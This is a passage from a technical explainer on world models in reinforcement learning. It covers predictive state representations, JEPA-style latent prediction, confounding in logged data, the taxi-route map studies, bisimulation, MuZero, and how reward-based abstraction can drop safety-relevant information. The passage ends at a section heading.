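| 2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 3 (goal) | 0 | 0 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |

If an agent doesn't know its square, its predictions are averages of these rows, weighted by its belief. At the start, its first two predictions are (0.33, 0.33). After one move east onto a blank square they are (0.45, 0.45), and after a second such move they are (0.22, 0.68).

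The agent can compute these numbers without using the squares at all. Let x be the chance of reaching the goal by one move east, and y the chance by one move west. If the agent is on a blank square, moves east and sees another blank, its new x is

$$x'=\frac{0.81-0.82\,x-0.71\,y}{1-x}$$

and a similar formula gives the new y. The denominator is the probability of seeing a blank. Putting in x = y = 0.33 gives 0.45, and putting in 0.45 gives 0.22. Someone who had never heard of the four squares could estimate the coefficients from a record of moves and observations.

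Littman and colleagues prove that a PSR never needs more tests than the smallest equivalent POMDP has states. Their proof builds the list of tests, starting with the empty test. It forms new tests by putting one action and observation in front of those already on the list, and keeps a new test only if its column of probabilities is not a weighted sum of the columns already there. For the five floating squares, this gives five tests. Two would be enough if the agent could update their probabilities with a nonlinear formula, because two successive probabilities in the falling sequence show how far the sequence has progressed.

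Researchers hoped PSRs would be easier to learn, because every number in them refers to something an agent can try. But finding a good set of tests is a separate problem, which *Closing the Learning-Planning Loop with Predictive State Representations* (2009) calls the discovery problem.

### More than one set of hidden states fits

Suppose a screen shows 0 or 1 at random, like the tosses of a fair coin. In one model, the world has a single state and the screen is pure noise. In another, the world jumps at random between two states and the screen shows the current state perfectly. Both models give every sequence of digits the same probability, so no amount of data from the screen can favor either one. But they have different transition functions, so a program that learns from observations alone has no single correct T to find.

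Jaeger (2000), in *Observable operator models for discrete stochastic time series*, works out how much freedom there is in choosing the state for a broad class of models without actions, which includes hidden Markov models. If two models make the same predictions and neither can be made smaller, an invertible linear map converts the state vectors of one into those of the other. Jaeger uses this freedom to choose coordinates in which each component of the state is the probability of some future event, which is also the idea behind predictive state representations (PSRs).

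Defining states by their predictions from the start removes the ambiguity. Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026), in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, put two histories in the same state if they give the same probabilities for all future observations, whatever the agent does next. This determines the states uniquely, but there can be infinitely many of them even when a POMDP needs only two. The tiger problem, for example, has two hidden states, but each further sound from the left produces a new belief with its own predictions, and so a new state, though one number is enough to tell all these states apart.

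### A clock with no finite set of hidden states

The opposite can also happen. Jaeger's "probability clock" is a process that needs only three predictions but has no hidden Markov model with a finite number of states. It produces a string of the letters a and b. Every b resets it. If t letters a have appeared since the last b, the probability that the next letter is another a is

$$\frac{3+\sin(t+1)+\cos(t+1)}{2\,(3+\sin t+\cos t)}$$

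with the angles in radians.

| Letters a since the last b | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of another a | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

The probability rises and falls as if a clock hand turned by one radian with every a. A full turn takes 2π steps, and because 2π is irrational, the hand never returns to exactly the same position. In a model with finitely many hidden states, such an oscillation must either die out or settle into a cycle with a whole number of steps. Jaeger's proof is geometric. The beliefs over n hidden states form a shape with at most n corners, and each update must keep them inside that shape. Only a round shape stays within itself under endless turns of one radian, so a shape with finitely many corners cannot produce this oscillation.

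The three numbers that suffice are the probabilities that the next letters are aa, that they are ab, and that the next letter is b. Just after a reset, these are 0.22, 0.33 and 0.45. Each update multiplies them by a fixed matrix and rescales the result. Some entries of the matrix are negative, so they cannot be transition probabilities. *Predictive State Representations* (Singh, James and Rudary, 2012) identifies this as the main reason PSRs can model more systems than POMDPs with finitely many states. The starting values in Jaeger's original recipe are sound for an angle of one radian but lead to negative "probabilities" for some other angles, a flaw that *An improved probability clock* (Jaeger, 2012) corrects.

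The number of a's since the last b is a state of the clock in the ordinary sense. It either increases by one or returns to zero, and it has the Markov property. The example therefore shows that a finite set of hidden states is not always enough, but it doesn't undermine the definition of a world model as a next-state predictor.

### Predicting the next observation from the history

If hidden states are partly a matter of choice, one could drop them and define a world model as a predictor of the next observation from the history and the action. Such a predictor determines the probability of any longer future, by the same multiplication as for states:

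$$\Pr(o_1,\dots,o_n\mid h,a_1,\dots,a_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\Pr(o_i\mid h,a_1,o_1,\dots,a_{i-1},o_{i-1},a_i)$$

Singh and colleagues go further and equate the system with the complete table of these probabilities, which has a row for every history and a column for every test. For them, a model is anything that can generate the table exactly, such as a POMDP or a next-observation predictor.

The two definitions are therefore equivalent for predicting observations. If the history counts as the state, a next-observation predictor is itself a next-state predictor, because the next history is the current one plus the action and the new observation, and only the observation is uncertain. If the reward matters, it must be included in the observations or predicted separately.

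A compact state has large advantages over a full history, mostly practical ones. Unlike a full history, a state recurs, so the agent can pool experience from many different pasts. A program can store a value for each state, as Dyna did, and plan with a fixed amount of memory. A large network that reads the whole history can get some of these benefits by treating similar histories alike, but it has then learned something like a state internally.

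Separate functions T and O also make it easier to adapt to a new sensor. If the can-collecting robot's unreliable charge meter is replaced with a better one, the battery still drains as before, so a robot with the correct T and O needs to change only O, whereas a robot that has learned to predict meter readings from past readings and actions has to learn again. But this advantage depends on having the right T, and the screen with random digits shows that observations may not determine it. The two models of that screen differ on whether a second, perfect sensor would always show the same digit as the first.

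### Reconstructing observations or predicting only in latent space

DreamerV3 has to reproduce the whole image from its latent state, including leaves and shadows that affect no decision. In 2022 Yann LeCun proposed an alternative, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). An encoder network turns each observation into a vector called an embedding, and a second network predicts the next observation's embedding. JEPA does not turn embeddings back into images. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* summarizes LeCun's argument as the claim that reconstructing pixels wastes capacity on irrelevant visual detail. The paper agrees that perfect images should not be the goal, but argues that reconstruction is a good way to find out what a compressed representation has lost.

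*LeWorldModel* (2026) is a recent system of this type that learns directly from pixels. *JEPA-x* (2026) gives its training loss as

$$\big\|g(Z_t,a_t)-z_{t+1}\big\|^2+\beta\,\Omega(z)$$

Here z is the embedding of a single observation, Z is a short history of embeddings, a is a block of actions and g is the predictor. The embedding of one image is generally not a state, so the predictor receives several embeddings. *MA-JEPA* (2026), a system for several agents, predicts embeddings of observations, then uses them to compute a separate latent state for the policy.

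Without the second term, the encoder can give every image the same embedding, and the predictor can get zero error by always outputting that embedding. Researchers call this useless solution collapse. A PSR can't collapse, because it predicts observations, which the learning program can't change to make them easier to predict. A JEPA learns its own targets, so it needs protection against collapse. *The Sense Paradigm for World Models* (2026) and *AVL-JEPA* (2026) describe the usual methods.

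| Protection against collapse | How it works |
|---|---|
| Slow target network | The targets come from a slowly changing copy of the encoder, and training can't adjust the copy to make prediction easier |
| Variance and covariance penalty | Each component of the embedding has to vary between images, and components must not duplicate each other |
| Gaussian penalty, the Ω in LeWorldModel's loss | The embeddings of many images together have to resemble a round, bell-shaped cloud |
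| Frozen encoder, as in the system DINO-WM | An encoder trained earlier for other purposes supplies the embeddings and no longer changes |

Dreamer 4 combines parts of both approaches in this dispute. It learns its codes by reconstruction, then freezes them and predicts only in the space of codes. Some other descendants of Dreamer have no image decoder. For example, *MuDreamer* (2024) learns its latent state by predicting rewards, values and actions.

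The evidence is mixed on which side is right. Hafner and colleagues tested DreamerV3 on 14 tasks, blocking either the image loss or the reward and value losses from shaping the latent state. Performance depended mostly on the image loss. This is good evidence that rewards alone provide too little training signal, but the test did not include a JEPA-style loss in place of the image loss.

*From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey, cites an experiment on video models which found that training to predict, rather than to reconstruct, made their latent vectors informative about actions. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) compares DreamerV3 with two versions that have no image decoder, but these also differ from it in other components, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reconstruction.

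The strongest practical result for JEPAs is V-JEPA 2 (2025), which learned from video and then from a modest amount of robot data. *Vision-Predictor-Action* (2026) reports that it could plan how to handle objects without training on the specific task, although it had to search through action sequences each time, which is slow. *UniJEPA* (2026) reports that it recognizes 77.3% of actions in a standard set of videos, up from 67.4% for the first V-JEPA. On a test of anticipating what a person in a kitchen will do next, its score rose from 31.8% to 39.7%. These results show that a system can learn a lot about video without reconstructing pixels, but not whether its embeddings contain everything a state needs.

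There are reasons to doubt that they do. *AVL-JEPA* points out that the usual penalties measure only overall statistics, such as how much the embeddings vary. Embeddings can vary a great deal because of the background and still omit the information that determines an action's outcome. For the can-collecting robot, they could record the office furniture in detail but leave out the battery.

Information can also be present in an embedding and have little effect on planning. Planners in these systems usually choose the actions whose predicted embedding is closest to the embedding of a goal image. Suppose an embedding records a cup's position in centimeters and adds 0.1 if the cup has tipped over. Another program could easily read off whether the cup is upright, but a planner given a goal image of an upright cup would choose a tipped cup in exactly the right place over an upright one a centimeter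 away. *The Sense Paradigm for World Models* reports a similar problem in experiments with a cup, where a slow target network, a variance penalty and LeWorldModel's Gaussian penalty each prevent collapse but leave tipped and upright cups mixed together in the embedding space.

*Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models* (Hu, Dubost and Zhong, 2026) adds a term to LeWorldModel's loss that makes distances between embeddings correlate with distances between the task-relevant parts of the true states. This improved planning in navigation and object handling. The method needs the true state during training, though not afterwards, so it is easier to use in a simulator than with real-world recordings.

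## Predicting what an action would do, and predicting what usually happens

A transition model takes both a state and an action as input. T(s, a, s′) has a value for every action in every state, including actions the agent would never choose there. For example, a can-collecting robot that searches on a low battery has a 0.4 probability of needing rescue, and the model includes this probability even if the robot's policy is always to recharge first.

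A program that learns from recorded behavior learns what tends to happen next, which depends partly on how the recorded agent chose its actions. Its predictions can differ from the transition function T if something missing from the record influenced both the agent's choice of action and the outcome. If the agent never took an action, the record contains no evidence about what that action does.

### A hidden cause of the action

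Suppose the robot has no charge meter, but a technician who can see the battery level tells it each morning to search or to wait. The battery is high on half of all mornings, regardless of what happened the day before. The technician orders a search on 90% of mornings when the battery is high and 10% of mornings when it is low. The log records only the order and whether somebody had to rescue the robot.

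| Battery (not in the log) | Mornings | Searches ordered | Rescues | Rescues if the robot searched every morning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| high | 500 | 450 | 0 | 0 |
| low | 500 | 50 | 20 | 200 |
| total | 1,000 | 500 | 20 | 200 |

The log shows 20 rescues in 500 searches, or 4%. A robot that searched every morning would need a rescue on 20% of them. Both figures average the same two probabilities, 0 for a high battery and 0.4 for a low one, but with different weights:

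$$\Pr(\text{rescue}\mid\text{search, in the log})=0.9\times0+0.1\times0.4=0.04$$

$$\Pr(\text{rescue}\mid\text{search, every morning})=0.5\times0+0.5\times0.4=0.20$$

In the log, an order to search is evidence that the battery is high, because the technician checked the charge first. Statisticians call the charge a confounder, a hidden cause of both the action and the outcome. A longer log would make the 4% more precise but would not remove the confounding.

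An insurer who pays for rescues while the technician is in charge should use 4%, but a robot that has to decide for itself should use 20%. The difference affects the choice between searching and waiting. A search earns 2 on a high battery and an average of 0 on a low one. The searches in the log earned 1.8 on average, compared with 1 for waiting. Without the technician, the average for searching falls to 1.0, the same as for waiting.

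Recording the charge would solve the problem. Once the charge is known, the order adds nothing to the prediction, and the log gives the same probabilities as T. In a POMDP the state stays hidden, but an agent that learns from its own experience still avoids the problem. It chooses actions from its own history, so its choices can't reveal anything about the state that the history didn't already contain. This isn't guaranteed when a system learns from somebody else's recordings, because that person may have acted on information the recordings lack. For example, a driver may have braked because of a siren that the camera didn't pick up.

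Random choices also help. If the technician decides by coin toss on some mornings and marks those mornings in the log, the searches on those mornings will have a rescue rate of about 20%.

### Actions the recorded agent rarely took

*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* requires a useful world model to predict "how the environment changes under intervention", not only how observations vary together. The usual tests provide little evidence of this ability. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) found that many of the roughly forty works it reviewed report only how well the model reconstructs recorded runs and how well the final policy performs.

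A more direct test is to change an action slightly and compare the predicted change in the outcome with the true one. Gaggar, Berry and Murphey (2026), in *Does Your World Model Know Actions Have Consequences?*, score a model by

$$AP=\frac{\|\hat\Delta-\Delta\|}{\|\Delta\|}$$

where Δ is the true change and Δ̂ the predicted one. A perfect model scores 0. A model that ignores the action predicts no change and scores 1, even if it predicts the expert's usual movements very well.

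Researchers retrained only the part of an existing world model for simulated robots that predicts the next latent state, using 100,000 interactions for each version. One version was trained on data from an expert policy, and another on data from the same policy with random noise added to its actions. The two versions predicted states about equally well, but the version trained with noise was more accurate at predicting the effects of changed actions, by about 16% when the robot pushed a cube and about 48% when it inserted a peg. A third version, trained on a uniform sweep of the workspace, did worst on both measures, so variety in the data is not enough by itself.

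The experiment covers only two tasks, and the test can be run only in simulators because it requires resetting the world to exactly the same state before each alternative action.

### Models of the environment, the agent and both together

Baltieri and colleagues argue that one should ask what a world model models before asking which variables it predicts. An environment model predicts observations given any sequence of actions, and an agent model predicts actions given any sequence of observations. A joint model has no inputs and predicts the actions and observations that will occur when a particular agent interacts with a particular environment.

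As before, two histories count as the same state if they lead to the same predictions. The three models predict different things, so they can need different numbers of states.

Their example has a hidden bit, 0 or 1. The action "reset" sets it by a fair coin toss, and "hold" leaves it unchanged. After either action, the agent gets a reading of the bit, and the reading is wrong with a fixed probability, here 0.2.

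An environment model has to cover an agent that holds any number of times in a row. Suppose every reading since the last reset, including the one that came with the reset, has been a 1. Each reading multiplies the odds that the bit is 1 by four, so the belief rises from 0.5 to 0.8, then 0.941, 0.985 and 0.996, without ever reaching 1. If the agent holds again at belief p, the probability of another 1 is 0.2 + 0.6p. The forecasts after one to four readings are therefore 0.680, 0.765, 0.791 and 0.798. The forecast keeps changing with each further reading, so there are infinitely many states, as in the tiger problem, even though a single number is enough to distinguish them.

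Now let a simple controller choose the actions. It resets, then holds once. If the reading after that hold is 1, it holds once more. Then it starts a new round with another reset. Only five situations can arise:

| Readings so far in this round | Next action | Belief that the bit is 1 | Probability that the next reading is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | reset | irrelevant | 0.50 |
| 1 | hold | 0.80 | 0.68 |
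| 0 | hold | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| 1, 1 | hold | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| 0, 1 | hold | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The belief at the end of a round does not matter because the reset erases the bit, so the joint model needs five states. The agent model needs three, one for each stage of the controller's routine.

The joint model can be small because it leaves out what would happen if the controller acted differently. To predict the reading after a given action, one divides the joint probability of the action and the reading by the probability of the action. After a first reading of 1, this works for "hold" but gives zero divided by zero for "reset".

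Baltieri and colleagues also define an environment model that covers only the actions the controller might take. All other actions lead to a single "unsupported" state. They prove that the joint model always determines this restricted model, which needs at most one more state than the joint model. In the example, the restricted model has six states.

So a network trained on this controller's runs could predict them perfectly and contain no information about a third hold in a row. The restricted model also reproduces any confounding in the record. For the technician's log, the same division gives 20/500, or 4%.

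### Taxi routes

A street map is a deterministic transition function that takes an intersection and a turn and returns the next intersection. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested whether a network can learn the map of Manhattan by predicting the next turn in a list of directions. Each list gave a start and a destination, then compass directions such as "N" or "SW". The map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets.

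The researchers took the start and end points from real taxi rides but generated the routes between them. They trained one network on shortest paths, another on "noisy" shortest paths, computed after randomly altering the street lengths, and a third on random walks.

All three did extremely well on the usual test, with nearly 100% of their top predictions being legal turns. Given a new start and destination, the first network found the true shortest path 97% of the time.

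Predicting legal moves can be a very weak test, though. Vafa and colleagues describe a game in which players drop disks into seven columns, each 1,000 disks high, until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

They therefore added two tests based on longer continuations. The compression test checks whether the network allows the same continuations after two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination. The distinction test takes routes that end in different situations and checks whether the network finds the continuations that are legal in only one of them. They also simulated detours by replacing some of the network's turns with random legal ones, and counted how many complete routes stayed legal and reached the destination.

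| Training routes | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid routes, no detours | 1% of turns replaced | 10% replaced | 75% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| shortest paths | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| noisy shortest paths | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

The correct map would score 1 or 100% throughout. The map Vafa and colleagues drew from the random-walk network's routes included streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets.

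In this experiment, the turns are both the actions and the events to predict. A network trained on shortest paths learns to predict the next turn of a driver who takes shortest paths, so it is close to a joint model of the driver and the city. A detour forces a turn that this driver would never take. Random walks include all kinds of turns at every intersection, much like the noisy actions in the robot experiment, and the network trained on them handles detours far better. Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in the board game Othello. A network trained on championship games failed as soon as they forced unusual moves, while one trained on artificial games played almost perfectly.

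Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) later got different results for the random-walk network in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, where they trained on the same random walks for six passes instead of one. A standard transformer then scored 0.65 for compression and completed 85% of routes with 75% of turns replaced. They also trained a version to predict its own next latent state from the current one and the next turn, which amounts to adding a next-state predictor. This version scored 0.71 for compression and completed 95% of the routes. A network trained to predict several turns ahead matched its completion rate but not its compression score, so a network can learn to handle detours without the next-state objective.

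In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found an accurate map inside the original random-walk network. For 99.6% of intersections, they could read the taxi's location from the network's internal activity with at least 90% accuracy. They also edited that activity to "move" the taxi to another intersection next to its destination. For 94% of intersections, the network then chose the right turn for the new location in more than half of the trials.

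The network's errors came mostly from losing track of the taxi's location. In POMDP terms, it had a good transition model but a poor estimate of the state. The network represents thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns, and late in a long ride the signal for the true location can become so weak that the signal for a wrong location dominates. The hardest detours forced the turn to which the network assigned the lowest probability. Strengthening the correct signal after every move raised the success rate on these detours from 63% to 72%.

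This also casts doubt on the compression test. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes, and the network located the taxi correctly at the end of both routes in every pair. Yet 94 pairs failed the test because of the difficulty of the whole ride.

The same method reliably recovered the location for only 13% of intersections in the network trained on shortest paths, and 17% in the one trained on noisy shortest paths. Both networks did contain a usable signal for the direction of the destination, which is most of what a driver needs when there are no forced detours. The original conclusion that these two networks lack a map still looks right.

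### Orbits without a law of gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues later trained a transformer on simulated orbits, which involve no actions (*What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, 2025). The model predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on a planet, and searched for a formula that matched its predictions. They got a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none resembled Newton's law.

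The data may explain part of the difficulty. The orbit of a light planet around a heavy sun hardly depends on the planet's own mass, but the force on the planet is proportional to it. Watching the orbit therefore gives almost no evidence of the planet's mass, whereas pushing the planet would soon reveal it. The data can't explain all of the difficulty, because three of the five formulas also left out the distance to the sun, which the recorded positions do reveal.

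The same study found that networks trained on Othello tend to group together boards with the same legal next moves. When a network was trained further to reconstruct the board, its incorrect reconstructions often allowed the same moves as the true board. Beckmann and colleagues found that the taxi network groups intersections in a similar way, though it also has an accurate map. A network that groups states by their legal moves may therefore still represent the individual states.

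### Actions inferred from video

Most video on the internet comes without a record of the actions behind it. A recording of a video game shows the character jump but not which button the player pressed. *Genie* (Bruce, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) trained a model to infer a set of actions from 30,000 hours of such recordings, all of two-dimensional platform games.

During training, an encoder receives the frames so far and the next frame, and summarizes the change as one of only eight codes, called latent actions. A decoder then predicts the next frame from the earlier frames and the code alone, so the code has to carry the most useful information that the earlier frames lack. A separate dynamics model learns to predict the next frame from the past frames and the codes.

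After training, the encoder is no longer needed. A player supplies a picture and picks a code from 0 to 7, the dynamics model generates the next frame, and the player picks again. At first the player doesn't know what each code does, but Bruce and colleagues found that the codes kept their meanings from one picture to another. They compare learning the codes to learning the buttons on a new controller.

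This gives users an input they can set freely at every step, which passive video prediction lacks. To measure how much control the codes give, Bruce and colleagues compared frames generated from the inferred codes with frames generated from random ones. A large difference shows that the codes affect the generated frames, but not that they match what the player did, since a code could just as well stand for a camera movement or an enemy's step.

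Another problem is that the encoder infers the action from its result. In a video of the four-square corridor, where one move in ten goes the wrong way, the frames show which way the agent went but not which way it was trying to go. The natural codes are therefore "went east" and "went west", which already include the chance outcome that T should describe. In a model built on these codes, choosing "went east" works every time, so a plan that needs three successful moves in a row looks certain to succeed. In the real corridor, it succeeds with probability 0.9³, or about 73%.

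A robot using such a model would also have to learn which motor commands correspond to which codes, and this requires at least some recordings with real actions.

The later Genie models have more familiar controls. Google DeepMind (2024) says a person or an AI agent can play Genie 2 with a keyboard and mouse. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's Genie 3 generates interactive 3D worlds that stay consistent*, Google DeepMind tests its game-playing agent SIMA inside Genie 3, which has no information about the agent's goals and responds only to its actions. Genie 3 therefore acts as an environment model in the scheme of Baltieri and colleagues. This does not guarantee that it responds correctly to actions that were rare in its training data.

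### An agent inside its own world

In a POMDP, actions are inputs from outside the modeled world. The agent affects the world only through these actions, and the transition function does not describe the agent. Real agents are part of the world they act on, a situation researchers call embedded agency. Baltieri and colleagues cite Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2020) as the inspiration for their joint model.

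The can-collecting robot's computer presumably runs on the same battery as its wheels. If the robot spends longer planning before a search, the battery is more likely to run flat. The next state then depends on how the robot chose its action as well as on the action itself. A designer can fix this by treating "plan for a minute, then search" as a separate action.

People who can predict the agent are harder to deal with. Suppose the office manager reads the robot's program and leaves a spare battery in the hall only if the program would ever search on a low charge. The program now affects the world through the manager as well as through the robot's actions. Like the charge in the technician's log, the program is a common cause of the action and the outcome. Adding the spare battery to the state restores the Markov property. But the robot's belief about the spare should then depend on its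 own program, and a standard POMDP can represent this dependence only in the initial belief.

A model that is part of the world is also too small to contain a full copy of it.

A joint model is a partial answer to the objection. Because it predicts the agent's actions, it can include any regular connection between the agent's workings and its surroundings, such as the battery drain from planning. It doesn't need a full copy of the agent to do this, since three stages were enough to predict everything the reset-or-hold controller does.

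A joint model is much less help in choosing an action. The reset-or-hold controller follows fixed rules, so the joint model gives its actual next action a probability of 1 and doesn't predict what would happen if it took the other action. To compare holding with resetting, an agent needs a model that accepts either action as an input. If the controller started using the five-state model to choose its actions, it might also stop following the routine that the model describes.

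## What reward contributes, and what remains when it is removed

In an MDP or a POMDP, reward ranks the futures that a transition model predicts. It also determines which outcomes matter, and therefore which differences between states a model can ignore.

### A lamp that affects nothing

Suppose the robot's office has a lamp that is on or off with equal probability at every step and has no effect on the battery, the cans or the rewards. A full description of the office now has four states instead of two, because each charge level can occur with the lamp on or off. A model that predicts the full state has to include the lamp. But the best policy is still to search on a high battery and recharge on a low one, and its values are still 16.9 and 15.3.

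The formal test for a difference that can be ignored is called bisimulation. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, define it as a way of sorting states into groups. Two states s₁ and s₂ can share a group only if, for every action a and every group C,

$$R(s_1,a)=R(s_2,a)\quad\text{and}\quad\sum_{u\in C}T(s_1,a,u)=\sum_{u\in C}T(s_2,a,u)$$

So the two states must earn the same immediate reward and have the same chance of leading to each group, though not necessarily to each individual state.

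The definition refers to the groups it is supposed to produce, but an algorithm can still find them. It starts with all states in one group and splits a group whenever two of its members fail the test. In the office, the first pass separates high from low, since a search earns 2 on average with a high battery and 0 with a low one. The second pass does not separate "high, lamp on" from "high, lamp off", because a search leads to the "high" group with probability 0.8 from either. The algorithm therefore stops at two groups, which are the two states of the original MDP.

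The idea is older than its use in reinforcement learning. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) traces it to Kemeny and Snell's 1960 work on when merging states of a Markov chain produces another Markov chain. According to *A Kernel Perspective on Behavioural Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* (2023), Milner and Park invented bisimulation itself around 1980, in the theory of concurrent programs.

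Ferns and colleagues also give an example of how much the grouping depends on reward. In a world with four states, only one earns a reward. If that reward is set to zero, all four states pass the test and fall into a single group. The same happens in the office. Without rewards, the first pass splits nothing, and a full battery ends up in the same group as a nearly empty one (assuming the robot can try the same actions with either). If we require observations to match instead of rewards, the lamp has to stay in the model if the robot can see it.

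Exact bisimulation is also very strict. If the lamp drew a tiny current, so that a high battery survived a search with probability 0.799 when the lamp was on, the two lamp settings would no longer count as equivalent. Ferns and colleagues therefore replace the yes-or-no test with a distance:

$$d(s_1,s_2)=\max_a\big(c_R\,|R(s_1,a)-R(s_2,a)|+c_T\,W_d(T(s_1,a,\cdot),T(s_2,a,\cdot))\big)$$

Here c_R and c_T are weights, and W_d is how far probability has to move to turn one distribution over next states into the other. Bisimilar states have distance zero, and states a small distance apart have similar optimal values.

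In *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020) trained an encoder to make distances between latent states match bisimulation distances. In a simulated highway drive, the encoder learned to ignore clouds, weather and the time of day. On a real road, rain lengthens the braking distance, so a correct bisimulation would have to distinguish rainy states from dry ones.

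In a POMDP the agent can't compare states, so Freed, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation*, apply the test to histories. Their example is a self-driving car whose model has to track traffic lights but not the leaves on nearby trees. Dreamer's image loss gives credit for both. They drop the image loss and train the latent state z to maximize

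$$\mathbb E\sum_t\Big[\log\frac{p(z_t\mid z_{t-1},a_{t-1})}{q(z_t\mid h_{t-1},a_{t-1})}+\log p(r_t\mid z_t,a_t)\Big]$$

In the first term, p predicts the next latent state from the previous one, while a competing network, q, predicts it from the full history. If q predicts better than p, the previous latent state has lost useful information, and training pushes the encoder to keep it. The second term requires z to predict the reward.

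This method had the highest average return on a set of control tasks with distracting backgrounds. On a set of robot tasks in realistic rooms, it did about as well as a version of DreamerV3 with more than three times as many parameters. Freed and colleagues note that their theorems don't guarantee that the leaves disappear, because an encoder that keeps the whole history also passes the test. The limited capacity of z pushes the encoder to discard them. Reward matters here too, because without the reward term a latent state that never changes would score perfectly. The same collapse can occur in a JEPA.

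### Value equivalence and MuZero

Bisimulation removes details from a model but keeps it accurate about everything else. A model can also be plainly wrong about the next state and still be good for planning. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, call two models value equivalent if they agree on the quantity

$$\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\Big[R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\,v(s')\Big]$$

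for every state s, every policy π in a chosen set and every function v in another chosen set. This is one step of the calculation that planners use to work out values.

In the slippery corridor, a program that minimized squared error predicted that a move east from square 3 would leave the agent there, when the move actually leads to square 2 or square 4 with equal probability. If v is 0, 5 and 10 on squares 2, 3 and 4, the true average is 5 and the false model also gives 5, so the error is harmless for this v. If v is instead 5, 10 and 5, because square 3 is the best place to be, the true average is still 5 but the false model gives 10.

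The more policies and functions a model has to serve, the fewer models qualify, and Grimm and colleagues prove that eventually only the true model does. In the four-square corridor, T consists of eight distributions over four squares. Each has three free numbers, for a total of 24. Getting one function v right for both actions fixes one number in each distribution, so three sufficiently different functions fix all 24. If the reward could turn out to be anything, value equivalence therefore requires the full transition function. This is probably the best argument for defining a world model as a next-state predictor when no reward is given.

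*Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) develops a looser condition, under which a model only has to get the long-run values of the chosen policies right. Rawat considers this version the closest to how MuZero learns.

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind that was trained without being given the rules. Its model has three parts. The first turns past observations into a hidden state. The second takes a hidden state and an action and returns the next hidden state and a reward. The third takes a hidden state and returns a value and a policy. The program chooses a move by using this model to search through possible sequences of actions.

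Training compares the model's predictions, marked with hats, with what happened in a recorded game over the next K = 5 steps:

$$\ell=\sum_{k=0}^{K}\big[\ell^{r}(r_{t+k},\hat r_k)+\ell^{v}(G_{t+k},\hat v_k)+\ell^{p}(\pi_{t+k},\hat\pi_k)\big]+c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

MuZero is trained to predict the reward received, the return (or the result of a board game) and the move probabilities from its search. The last term in its loss function keeps the network's weights small. No term compares the hidden state with the image or with the true state of the game. If a lamp flickered beside the board, MuZero's hidden state could leave it out without predicting these targets any worse.

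MuZero matched its predecessor AlphaZero in Go, chess and shogi, although only AlphaZero was given the rules. On 57 Atari games, MuZero's median score was about 20 times that of a human player, slightly above the previous best.

The second part of the model has the form of a transition model, but its predictions may be reliable only for behavior similar to what it was trained on. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) trained dozens of MuZero agents on three simple games and used each agent's model to estimate the value of various policies. The estimates were worse for policies that differed more from the one that had collected the training data. MuZero still plays well, partly because its search favors moves to which its policy already assigns high probability, and the model is more accurate for those moves. The researchers suspect that the model mostly helps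 MuZero represent values and policies, and helps less with finding better ones.

### Enough for the task but not for safety

Now suppose the lamp lights up whenever somebody is on a ladder in the hall. The robot's reward still depends only on cans and rescues of the robot, so "lamp on" and "lamp off" still pass the bisimulation test, and a model may merge them. If the office manager later adds the rule "stay out of the hall while the lamp is on", a planner using the merged model cannot apply it, because the model's states no longer record the lamp.

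*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes task sufficiency from safety sufficiency. Two histories can lead to the same predictions of reward and still differ in something the agent needs to know to choose a safe action. The paper lists this as a particular risk of models like MuZero, in which rewards and tasks largely determine what the model preserves.

They also suggest a way to find errors of this kind. Let G(M) be the list of safety-relevant conclusions that a planner draws from a model M, such as which plans are allowed and which is safest. An error that turns M into M′ is decision-critical if

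$$G(M)\ne G(M')$$

If the robot's model includes the lamp, it rules out a trip through the hall when somebody is on the ladder. Omitting the lamp removes that restriction, so the error is decision-critical even though both models predict the same number of cans. An error in the carpet's color might be larger in pixels but change nothing on the list.

The argument is logical, so it applies to any reward that leaves out something important. How often this causes trouble is a separate question, since a network that is free to discard information about the lamp might still keep it. One remedy is to have the model predict a safety cost as well as the reward, as in the general definition that Wang and colleagues use, but this protects only against hazards that someone thought to include in the cost. Predicting whole images isn't a complete remedy either, because a model with limited capacity may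 use it to predict the leaves, and realistic images can hide physical errors.

### Taking the reward away

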